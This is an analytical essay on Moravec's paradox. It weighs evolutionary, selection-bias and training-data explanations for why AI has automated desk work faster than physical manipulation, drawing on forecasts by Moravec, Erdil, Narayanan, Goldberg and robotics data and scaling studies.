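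His forecast for robots did much worse. In the 1991 essay, he predicted that between 2000 and 2010, general-purpose robots with about the brainpower of a reptile would clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, using separate software for each job. Robots that learned from reward and punishment would follow by 2020, robots that rehearsed tasks in simulation by 2030, and robots that could also reason by 2040. After 2050, machines could replace people in every essential task. Moravec said the first generation would need a billion operations per second. Ordinary computers passed that speed early in the 2000s, but no general-purpose robot was cleaning bathrooms by 2010.

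Moravec expected physical work to be automated too, with robots doing housework decades before machines could reason about the world as people do. In 1997 he compared progress in AI to a flood rising over a landscape. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2050. People who cite the paradox to argue that physical work will be automated last tend to forget that he also put social interaction on the peaks.

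### Four claims under one name

People use "Moravec's paradox" for at least four different claims:

- a report that the programs of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned much better than they perceived or moved;
- a claim about cost, that perception and movement take far more computing than reasoning does;
- a general law that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and the reverse;
- a rule for forecasting, that desk jobs will be automated before manual ones.

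Moravec's historical report is sound. Computers of the period played good chess but were very poor at image recognition and walking. However, the "reasoning" they did well was limited to closed problems with clean inputs. Moravec himself made fun of medical programs that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Computers also could not use language fluently, even though writing is cognitive work.

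The claim about cost is partly right. According to Moravec, AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. If matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS, a robot of that period had a thousandth of the computing power it needed just to detect edges at human speed, and better programming could not have made up the difference.

But chess counts against the claim. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Moravec estimated the machine's power at about 3 million MIPS. This was a thirtieth of his estimate for the whole brain, and he took it as support for that estimate because Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction. In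 the same paper, Moravec thought 10,000 MIPS would be enough for a robot to find objects in a cluttered bin by sight, so by his own figures beating Kasparov took 300 times as much computing. Chess came first largely because computer companies lent their best machines to it for the publicity.

The other cases don't fit the claim about computation much better. Language models have needed far more computation than image classifiers. The largest took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a machine running at Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second would need over 3,000 years for that. He foresaw factories training robots on bigger computers and then copying the results, but he suggested machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own. The policies that keep legged robots upright, by contrast, can run on a computer that the robot carries.

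Robin Hanson had raised a related objection in the 1998 commentary. He wrote that many AI researchers had avoided the fields in which Moravec showed progress keeping pace with computer speed, such as chess and handwriting recognition, because they expected speed to be the limit there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster computers wouldn't necessarily help with those. Moravec answered that intelligence would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed. He also conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got 100 trillion operations per second, the speed he had assigned to the brain. Robotics researchers now have computers that fast.

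The paradox fails as a general law. Chess fits it, because chess is hard for people and fairly easy for machines. But recognising objects in photographs is effortless for people, and by 2015 software was making fewer errors than a trained human on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of picture. Children learn to talk without lessons, and language models were writing fluently by 2022, three years before one reportedly achieved a near-perfect score on the Putnam mathematics competition. The skill that is easier for people came first, which is the reverse of what the law predicts. Walking took machines much longer than chess, as the law predicts, but two-legged robots now walk and climb stairs. If the law were restricted to tasks that machines still do badly, such as using their hands, it would only describe the current state of robotics. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, goes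 further and denies that the paradox has any predictive power.

The forecasting rule doesn't follow from any of this, because automating one skill doesn't necessarily automate a job. Deep Blue's victory put no chess professionals out of work, and a robot that can walk still can't stock a shelf unless it can also grasp things. Image recognition helps with both reading scans at a desk and driving a taxi, so it doesn't suggest that either kind of work will be automated first. Fluent language does support the rule, since it brought software into most kinds of office work at once. But it is also the clearest exception to the general law, so people who expect desk jobs to go first because machines can now write are relying on a development that Moravec's observation gave no reason to expect.

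Of the four claims, only the historical report holds up fully. The forecast about jobs may still be right, but it has to be supported by evidence about today's training data, robot bodies and costs.

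## Whether evolution explains the paradox and whether it predicts anything

Moravec thought evolution explained why machines were so bad at perception and movement. If he was right, forecasters might be able to use that explanation to predict which skills machines will acquire next. They can't do this from his observation alone.

His argument in *Mind Children* goes roughly like this:

1. The brain is a product of natural selection, which preserves improvements from one generation to the next.
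2. Perception and movement are very old. Moravec credited the sensory and motor parts of the brain with "a billion years of experience", whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
3. Selection has therefore had about 10,000 times as long to improve the brain's methods for seeing and moving as its methods for reasoning.
4. To match people at an old skill, a machine has to do as well as those highly refined methods, so old skills are harder to automate.

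This would also explain why the paradox surprises people. As Moravec put it, we are "so good that we make the difficult look easy".

A billion years is generous, since nervous systems are probably 600 or 700 million years old, but the ratio is very large either way. The last step of the argument is much weaker, because a machine can match what the brain achieves by a different method. Evolution has refined legs for hundreds of millions of years, yet cars are faster than horses on roads. Long selection also makes a skill hard to match only if there was a lot to improve. If evolution had found a nearly perfect method early, the remaining time would have added little.

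### A genome too small to hold a brain

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, based a new version of the argument on the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing the strength of each one in a byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold less than a gigabyte, so it can't list the connections. At most it can specify the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some basic instincts.

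On this view, evolution did not train the brain in the way that engineers train a neural network. It was more like a long series of engineers improving the design of the network and the training method, with each new brain then learning almost from scratch. Erdil estimates how much computation that learning takes, counting each signal at a synapse as roughly one operation:

100 trillion synapses × 1 to 100 signals per second = 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second

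10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

The largest language models have already used more than that and have read far more text than any person could. Erdil argues that if the brain's learning methods were no better than theirs, AI would already be superhuman. So the brain must learn at least some tasks more efficiently. It can't have this advantage on every task, because many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about the text fairly accurately.

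Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. He added the second condition because basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He argues that selection for communication was weak until human culture took off, because an animal gains little from communicating well when others of its species communicate badly.

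That answer is only partly convincing. Many animals depend on alarm calls and mating songs, so selection for communication can't always have been weak. How fast computers exchange data is also a poor measure of skill, since it doesn't show whether they can work out what is worth communicating. Nobody has measured how strongly selection acted on each human skill, so Erdil's second condition could be used to explain away almost any evolutionarily old skill that turns out to be easy for machines.

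### Whether evolution built in the skills themselves

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) had started from the same mismatch between genome and brain but concluded that most animal behaviour is innate. For example, a colt can walk within hours of birth, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador thinks the genome contains rules for wiring the brain, which take up much less space than a list of connections.

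Experiments give this some support. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* describes old experiments on tadpoles, which behaved normally after growing up in a drug that was supposed to block all their neural activity. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks. They trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and a second network of about 2,000 parameters to generate the first one's connections. The generated network classified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own. Full training gave about 98%, and guessing would give 10%.

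So a description 322 times smaller than a network can encode both a skill and a way of learning one. But digit recognition is a simple task, and Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the human cortex would need compression by a factor of 100,000 to a million. When they repeated the experiment with colour photographs, the generated network started better than an untrained one but then learned no faster.

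If Zador is right about movement, Erdil's figure of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP leaves out much of the training behind it, because evolution did that part. Robots would then need more training than the figure includes. But engineers might find wiring rules as compact as the genome's, which would give robots a similar head start. Human babies take about a year to walk, so the case for innate movement is weaker for people than for horses.

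Moravec also believed that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If so, machines should struggle to reason well until they can see and move, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast that desk work will be automated first. Zador drew a similar conclusion in 2019, suggesting that AI should aim for the intelligence of a mouse, after which human intelligence might be "only a small step away". Language models have since become good at mathematics without having bodies, though they may have acquired some sensorimotor knowledge indirectly from what people have written.

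### Erdil's rule for forecasters

Erdil turns the evolutionary argument into a rule. Long selection for an important skill leaves people similarly good at it, and people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so skills that vary little look easy. According to Erdil, people think chess is harder than language and language harder than controlling their muscles, when the real order is the reverse. His rule is that the larger the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training, the earlier AI should automate the task. He offers it as one signal among many and admits that it doesn't always work.

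Erdil's essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Stuart Buck offered a simpler explanation in a comment. He argued that walking and talking seem easy because nobody remembers learning them in the first few years of life. Another commenter replied that nearly everyone reaches a high level in these skills with the effort of a normal upbringing, whereas equal effort at chess or mathematics would leave people at very different levels. Buck then pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whom hardly anyone could match however much they trained.

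The reply was that walking and running are ancient activities, unlike gymnastics and basketball. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to the best players. But the walker and the record holder have not had equal training, and the comparison is between finishing times in running and wins or losses in chess. Without a common unit, it's hard to say whether running ability varies less than chess ability.

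Variance can also be low because a task is simple. Almost every adult plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) equally well because anyone can learn to play it perfectly. We would expect the game to be automated late if we used Erdil's rule alone, but writing a program to play it is a standard exercise for beginners.

### How his predictions look now

Using the rule together with the supply of training data, Erdil listed work that he expected AI to automate relatively early, at least in part:

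- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research;
- software engineering;
- novels, music and digital art, where it isn't essential for the artist to be human;
- much of senior management, though he expected AI to make managers more productive and people to keep the posts for social and legal reasons.

He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because their work takes dexterity. On his account, that reason doesn't apply to teachers and pharmacists, who usually work in person but without complex perception or movement. His criterion is therefore different from whether a job can be done from home.

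His prediction about mathematics has held up best. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, cite recent AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. AI has also improved at software. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that OpenAI's o3 model could complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people 110 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, reached that success rate only on tasks that take people two seconds, and models released since o3 can do considerably longer tasks. However, most software tasks in such tests have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they leave out much of an engineer's job.

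The other two predictions are hard to check. Software now produces many stories, songs and pictures, but if readers still prefer human novelists, Erdil could say that novels are a case where the artist has to be human. And if managers become more productive but keep their jobs, employment figures will look much the same as if AI had no effect.

Plumbers and mechanics still do their work by hand, as Erdil expected. Driving fits his view less well. He said that jobs with high perceptual demands, which driving has, would be difficult to automate, yet driverless taxis are already in service.

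Erdil deserves only moderate credit for his successful predictions. By December 2024 language models were already writing a lot of code, and anyone who thought that AI does best where training data are abundant would have made much the same predictions about software and art. Telling the two explanations apart requires a task for which they predict different results. Senior management is one, since Erdil thinks performance varies hugely while data are scarce, but that prediction is also the hardest to check.

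Erdil has also discussed the paradox in a wider sense. According to the description of *Epoch AI's Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast on which he appeared, the paradox extends to "practical skills like agency and common sense", which remain challenging for AI despite progress in reasoning. Most office jobs need both. If these skills are as hard for machines as movement is, the paradox no longer gives a clear reason to expect office work to be automated before physical work.

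### An index of job tasks

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to make Erdil's theory measurable. Schaal had three AI models rate about 19,000 task descriptions from the O*NET database on four scales, each from 0 to 2, with 2 the most automatable:

- performance variance, or how much trained workers in the same profession differ in productivity;
- data abundance, or how many digital examples of the task exist;
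- tacit knowledge, with high scores for tasks that need little of it;
- the "algorithmic efficiency gap", with low scores where the human brain has an advantage over software.

A task's score is the average of its four ratings, and an occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting double. Management, science and other technical occupations scored highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction lowest. Among individual occupations, online merchants and logistics analysts were near the top, while riggers and power-line installers were near the bottom. Schaal regards these results as consistent with the paradox and with Erdil's list.

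But the paradox was already built into the models' instructions. The models had to give a task 0 on the efficiency gap if it required significant physical manipulation, such as plumbing repairs, and 0 on data abundance if people mainly demonstrate it physically. A task with both zeros can average at most 1 out of 2, even if workers differ enormously in how well they do it, so construction was very unlikely to rank first.

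The variance ratings, the new part of the theory, are also guesses. The models used a description of each task to estimate how much workers differ at it, and Schaal did not check the estimates against productivity records. The instructions even included the explanation that high variance suggests a task evolution hasn't optimised.

Schaal's other evidence is that the index correlates at 0.72 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and her co-authors. Those scores also put physical tasks near zero, so the two indices would agree whether or not robots will soon be able to do physical work. The ratings were not always stable either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three models, rated many kinds of technicians as highly exposed, apparently because of the word "technician" in their job titles, and pharmacy technicians ended up among the five most exposed occupations. Testing the theory would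 require comparing the variance ratings with what machines later learn to do.

### Narayanan's objection

Early in 2026, Arvind Narayanan argued in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody had properly tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. Narayanan says AI researchers instead think of tasks that interest them, and that these come mostly from two of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI.

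Narayanan denies that the paradox predicts anything. In his view it only describes what researchers find worth working on. They are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing football, because people show that the tasks can be done. They are also interested in tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, because these are so useful. But nobody writes papers about tasks that are easy for both, like judging how bright a picture is, and few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts.

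A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each group, and researchers remember only 5 from each of the two groups that bore them:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 5 remembered | 25 tasks, all remembered |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, all remembered | 25 tasks, 5 remembered |

When the rows and columns have equal totals, as they do here, the correlation is the share of tasks that are easy for both people and AI or hard for both, minus the share that are easy for one and hard for the other. For all 100 tasks, that is 50/100 − 50/100 = 0, so how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for AI. For the 60 tasks that researchers remember, it is 10/60 − 50/60, or about −0.67, a strong negative correlation that comes entirely from forgetting the other 40.

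An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, made the same point and suggested that the true correlation is close to zero. Neither the post nor Narayanan's essay measures the correlation, and nobody really could, because there's no agreed list of all tasks to sample from.

### Partial tests

Studies within particular kinds of cognitive work have usually found that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are either positively correlated or unrelated. In Kwa and colleagues' 170 software-related tasks, AI models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, and human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models (2025)* found weak to moderate positive correlations (0.28 to 0.42) between difficulty for models and for human players of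 the New York Times Spelling Bee. *Autoscoring Anticlimax (2026)* found that disagreement between human markers of short written answers did not reliably predict how well language models would mark them.

Such results fit a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrew Ng better than they fit the paradox. Ng suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think (2021)* argues that this vastly underestimates the complexity of unconscious perception and thought, so Ng's rule may work no better than the paradox outside a narrow range of tasks.

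An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how both rules could seem true. They gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five kinds, and estimated difficulty from how long people took and how much reasoning text the models generated. Within each kind, puzzles that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, largely because arithmetic puzzles were the hardest kind for people and the easiest for the models, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

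The forecast that desk work will be automated first compares desk work with physical work, so it could be right even if the desk tasks that people find harder are also harder for AI. But five kinds of puzzle are far too few to establish a general pattern, and none of these studies includes a physical task.

### Whether the rule works for existing jobs

A forecaster could answer Narayanan that a rule about automation only has to work for tasks that employers pay people to do, so ignored tasks such as playing noughts and crosses or building a sphere around a star don't matter. If paid tasks were distributed like the 60 in the example, −0.67 would be the right figure to use.

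This is a fair point about which tasks to count, but the rule still fails. Employers tend to stop paying people for work that machines do easily, whether or not people find it hard. Machines replaced lift operators, whose job was easy, as well as the human "computers" who did difficult calculations for astronomers. Most of the work that remains is work that machines couldn't do, or couldn't do cheaply, from cleaning hotel rooms to picking shares. Nearly all of these remaining jobs have been hard for AI, so the correlation among them is of very little use to a forecaster.

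A forecaster needs to know which of the remaining tasks will become easy for AI next. Since 2022, the tasks that have become easy include programming and advanced mathematics, which most people find hard, but also driving a taxi, which most adults could learn. That record gives the rule some support, but it covers only a few years, and the supply of training data could explain much of it.

Narayanan also warns against taking comfort from the paradox. People used to cite computer vision as an example of it, until software became much better at recognising objects around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that advance dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but researchers had largely not yet used graphics chips to run them. Narayanan thinks a similar breakthrough in robotics could come at any time. He is less worried about failing to predict it, since new technology usually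 takes years to spread. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to replace steam power with electricity.

### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

Narayanan's other main claim is that reasoning has been easy for machines only in closed domains such as chess, not in open-ended ones that require common sense. He called AI reasoning that could replace human expertise in law or scientific research "still very much unsolved". One reason he suggests is the lack of verifiers. A chess program can play millions of games and have each result scored immediately, but there is no comparable way to score millions of legal arguments.

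The mathematical results of 2026 make that description look out of date for at least one kind of research, but they fit his explanation rather well. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so mathematics gives a model much clearer feedback than law or biology does, even when it is difficult and original.

In the worker evaluations that Mertens and colleagues collected, legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, but workers still rated 49.8% of the models' legal answers good enough to use without edits. The best current models can do better than this, because the average includes models from 2023 and 2024. But the workers judged only one task at a time, and a lawyer also has to decide which tasks a case requires, so the models are further from replacing lawyers than the average suggests.

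AI progress also does not seem to stop where tasks become less tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", which covered features such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. These were still software and research tasks with a scoring rule, so they are only weak evidence about running a company or arguing a new point of law.

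If Narayanan is right about open-ended work, many desk jobs will last longer than Erdil's list implies, but jobs such as plumbing may too, because they require common sense as well as dexterity.

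## Why training data favours work done on computers

The supply of training data may explain the order of automation better than evolution does. AI models learn mostly from examples, so they do best at jobs that people have recorded in detail. People have recorded far more writing and programming than plumbing.

### What text records and video leaves out

To learn a task by imitation, a model needs examples that pair what someone perceived with what they did next. Text contains many such pairs. A language model learns by predicting each word from the words before it, and when the task is writing, the action is writing the next word. A 5,000-word contract therefore provides about 5,000 examples of a lawyer choosing what to write next. Code is even more useful for training, because programmers also keep a history of their changes, including the bugs and how they fixed them.

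A video of a plumber tightening a joint captures much less of the work. It shows roughly where his hands went, but not how hard he turned the wrench, what he felt just before he stopped, or what commands his muscles received. Those commands wouldn't suit a robot's motors anyway. Before a robot can imitate him, engineers have to reconstruct his movements in three dimensions from flat video, guess the forces, and work out which motor commands would have the same effect.

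Roboticists have not agreed on a substitute for the web as a source of training data. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, the robotics researcher Springenberg treated finding one as a major open research question.

### Practice is cheaper on a computer

Models can also learn by trial and error, and many software tasks are well suited to this. To train a model to fix bugs, for example, engineers can run a thousand copies of a faulty program at once, let the model attempt a fix in each, score every attempt with automatic tests, and restore all the copies in seconds.

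Suppose a robot is learning to fold a towel. If each attempt takes two minutes and someone needs another minute to crumple the towel and put it back, one robot can make 20 attempts an hour, or 480 in a day without breaks. Making a thousand attempts at once takes a thousand robots. Someone also has to judge each attempt, or build a system that can, and a bad attempt may damage the robot or whatever is near it.

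The work of stopping robots and resetting scenes also slows down testing, and it is easy to overlook. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of recent research, *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, that benchmark results usually give a final success rate but little detail about how often a person stopped the robot or reset the scene after a failure.

### OpenAI's robot hand

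OpenAI tried to avoid these costs by using simulation. In 2017 it set out to make a five-fingered robot hand solve a Rubik's Cube. A conventional algorithm chose which face to turn, and a neural network learned how to move the fingers. The network practised only in a simulator, which kept changing the friction, the size of the cube and other conditions so that the real hand would seem like one more variation. By 2019 the network had about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand could then solve the cube, but it succeeded only about 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles.

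OpenAI later closed its robotics team, as became public in 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said that a lack of data had held robotics back while other fields had plenty. A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to have been the problem. Epoch AI estimates that training the 2019 robot hand took 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly half as much as OpenAI's language model GPT-2 took that year. In 2020 GPT-3 took about 360 times as much as the hand, and there was enough text to put that much computing power to use.

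One company's decision is weak evidence, since OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to focus on language. The 13,000 years of practice are more informative because they produced only one skill with one kind of object. The number of hours in a robot dataset therefore means little unless the tasks and objects vary.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has put a number on the shortage. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*, reasons as follows:

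1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that go into training a large vision-language model, which handles both.
2. The largest robot dataset of the kind he thinks necessary, video combined with the robot's movements, held about one year of data. Many robots and operators had collected it in less than a year.
3. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take 100,000 years.

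Goldberg doesn't show the conversion from text to time, but it is easy to reconstruct. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, makes a similar comparison using a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, where tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes. At those rates:

300 words × 1.3 tokens = 390 tokens per minute

390 tokens × 60 minutes × 8,766 hours = about 205 million tokens per year of nonstop reading

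205 million tokens × 100,000 years = about 20 trillion tokens

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A person would need 73,000 years to read that many, so Goldberg's figure is about right for text.

The comparison with robots is much shakier, because it treats an hour of robot data as equivalent to an hour of reading. Roboticist Chris Paxton notes in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* that a single camera image takes at least hundreds of tokens. If an image takes 200 and the robot records ten a second, an hour of video contains 7.2 million tokens, about 300 times as many as an hour of reading. By that measure, robots would need only about 325 years of recordings to match the language models. But most images nearly repeat the one before, so Paxton guesses that each contains only one useful token. That gives 36,000 tokens an hour, fairly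 close to the 23,400 for reading. Goldberg's comparison is therefore reasonable if Paxton's guess is.

Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says robots will probably need much more than language models because a robot's task is more complex. But they may need less robot data because engineers often start from a model that has already learned from the web what a towel is. They then train it on robot data to make a robot foundation model, which learns to control robots from broad data before engineers adapt it to particular tasks.

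Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years therefore measures how scarce robot data are. It can't predict when general-purpose robots will arrive, and he doesn't use it that way. He told UC Berkeley News, in an interview that The Robot Report carried, that he didn't expect humanoid robots to gain within ten years the abilities that technology leaders claim for them. He does think general-purpose robots will eventually be common.

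### More data or better models of physics

The journal published *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) on the same day as Goldberg's editorial. The paper is a written version of a debate held that May at a robotics conference in Atlanta. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the speakers' positions.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for relying on data. Rus said that physics gives clean models of controlled environments, but that their assumptions fail elsewhere. Volunteers in her laboratory cook while wearing sensors that record fingertip pressure, muscle movements and gaze. These recordings supply some of the information missing from ordinary video. Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples. As its dataset grew, the robot began to recover from mistakes without being programmed to.

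Aude Billard replied that robotics differs from language because real data are scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. She warned that collecting more data without an underlying structure could produce brittle systems. Leslie Kaelbling worried about systems that work "until they suddenly don't", while Frank Park argued that engineers could use physics to choose what data to collect. Animesh Garg wanted to combine the approaches. Tedrake also thought robotics would probably need both, and that it might take decades.

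The people cited here disagree about how far engineers can reduce the amount of data that robots need, though none claimed that robots already have enough. The answer matters for forecasts because, if geometry and physics can supply much of what a language model had to learn from text, robots will need far less than 100,000 years of recordings.

Goldberg wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then collect data while the robots work. He has a stake in this advice because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which does this with package-sorting machines.

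### Where robot data come from

Teleoperation gives the most complete data, because engineers can record video and the exact position of every joint together. But eight hours of an operator's work produces only eight hours of data. The equipment has become cheaper, though. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton credits much of the recent progress to two projects, ALOHA and UMI. A complete four-armed kit based on ALOHA costs a bit over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. With UMI, a person does the task while holding a portable gripper. This makes it easy to record in ordinary kitchens because no robot has to be there, but the person may reach places the robot can't.

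Simulation can supply exact motor commands and instant resets, and engineers can produce more simulated data by running more computers. It works well for flying, walking and even backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on friction, small deformations and the precise points of contact. According to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Better simulators would reduce this problem, and frontier models might help to build them. Engineers can also use simulation to add to real data. Paxton cites an experiment in which researchers turned 10 real demonstrations per task into 1,000 simulated ones.

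Human video is by far the most plentiful source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, more than a third of his 100,000, and the footage shows more kitchens and workshops than any laboratory could build. But video doesn't record forces, touch or motor commands, and he doesn't expect anyone to extract precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. Domae and colleagues find that current video models mostly specify what change a robot should make. The robot still needs a way to make that change and to correct itself when an object slips.

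Robots already at work produce real data while customers pay for the service. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. Waymo's driverless taxis collect data in the same way. But data from sorting packages is of little use for teaching a robot to cook, and most industrial robots repeat nearly identical movements, which hardly anyone records. General-purpose robots would collect far more varied data, but companies can't deploy them until they work.

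By 2026, several companies had training sets much larger than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's calculation. The Tencent and Qwen figures below come from *Tencent and Qwen Trained Robot Policies Without Teleoperation*, and the other figures are the companies' own claims.

| Dataset | What it contains | Hours | Years, if nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, for its first model, π0 (2024) | Robot data | 10,000 | 1.1 |
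| Ambi Robotics (2025) | Package-sorting machines at work | 193,000 | 22 |
| Generalist AI, for GEN-0 (2025) | Real-world handling of objects | 270,000 | 31 |
| Tencent (2026) | People using a fingertip device based on UMI | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) | Open robot datasets, human video and other material | 38,100 | 4.3 |
| Xiaomi, initial training (2026) | Movements not tied to a particular robot | 100,000 | 11 |
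| Xiaomi, later training (2026) | Robots in real homes | 7,200 | 0.8 |

The totals include very different kinds of data. For example, *Qwen-RobotManip* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Qwen's hours are re-rendered versions of other data, which leaves about 12,700 hours of original material. Even 31 years is 0.03% of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

### Data from one robot may not suit another

The total hours of recorded robot movement overstate how much data any one robot can use. Every language model can train on the same text, but a recording of a robot's movements is specific to that robot's body. The same instruction to move the gripper slightly forward can make a different robot press harder on an object. A shorter arm that copies the gripper's path may fail to reach the object or may hit something.

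Domae and colleagues call the distance between a shared model or dataset and a working robot the "embodiment gap". They sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by what each shares between robots and by where most of the remaining work lies. Systems that share plans, such as "pick up the cup", need a robot that can already pick up cups. Systems that share movements need engineers to match the commands to the new robot's controls and then deal with grip and force.

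None of the 21 fell into the category where the main remaining work is stopping safely and recovering from failure. The survey attributes this to researchers having neglected the problem rather than to their having solved it. The classification is rough, though, since the three researchers who made it agreed completely on only 7 of the 21.

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by making many identical robots, since each can then use all the others' data. That would favour large manufacturers over laboratories that pool recordings from a dozen kinds of robot arm.

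### How much more data helps

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that measured how robots improved with more data, larger models or more training compute. They fitted curves of the form

error rate = (A / D)^α + E

where D is the amount of data, E is the error that no amount of data removes, and A is a constant. The exponent α shows how quickly extra data reduces the error. They fitted curves of the same form for model size and compute. If E is zero, their median exponents imply the following:

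| Resource | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.217 | 24 times |
| Model size | 0.172 | 56 times |
| Training compute | 0.105 | 736 times |

More data helped much less with unfamiliar tasks. The average exponent was 0.389 for tasks that the robot had seen in training and 0.155 for those it hadn't. Halving the error rate would take about 6 times as much data for familiar tasks and nearly 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones. A robot that works in strangers' homes will constantly encounter objects and rooms that weren't in its training data, so its data needs would be closer to the second figure.

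Across the experiments, the median best success rate was 70%. Cutting failures from 30% to 1% takes nearly five halvings. If each halving takes 24 times as much data, a robot would need about 6 million times as much in total. I wouldn't take this extrapolation literally, since the median experiment varied the amount of data only tenfold.

The fits are also weaker than they look. Many of the experiments have only three data points, and a curve with three parameters can pass through almost any three points. Laboratories use different tasks and definitions of success, and they often test robots under conditions that overlap with the training data. The compute exponent comes from a single paper. Sartor and Thompson suggest that robots improve faster with scale than language models, but the language model exponents, which lie between 0.05 and 0.095, describe errors in predicting text, which aren't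 comparable with failed attempts to pick something up.

Variety in the training data may help more than quantity. Sartor and Thompson cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which the exponents for the number of different objects and environments were between 0.446 and 0.844. At those rates, halving the error takes only about two to five times as many objects or environments. Each policy in that experiment learned a single task, so the result may not extend to general-purpose robots.

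### Robot models use little compute

If data are the bottleneck, companies should be training robot models with less compute than they have available, and they appear to be. Epoch AI compared the largest robot models for handling objects with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In August 2025 the trend in training compute for the robot models was about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1% of the trend for frontier models. Epoch AI doubts that limited access to compute explains the difference, because many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train much larger language models.

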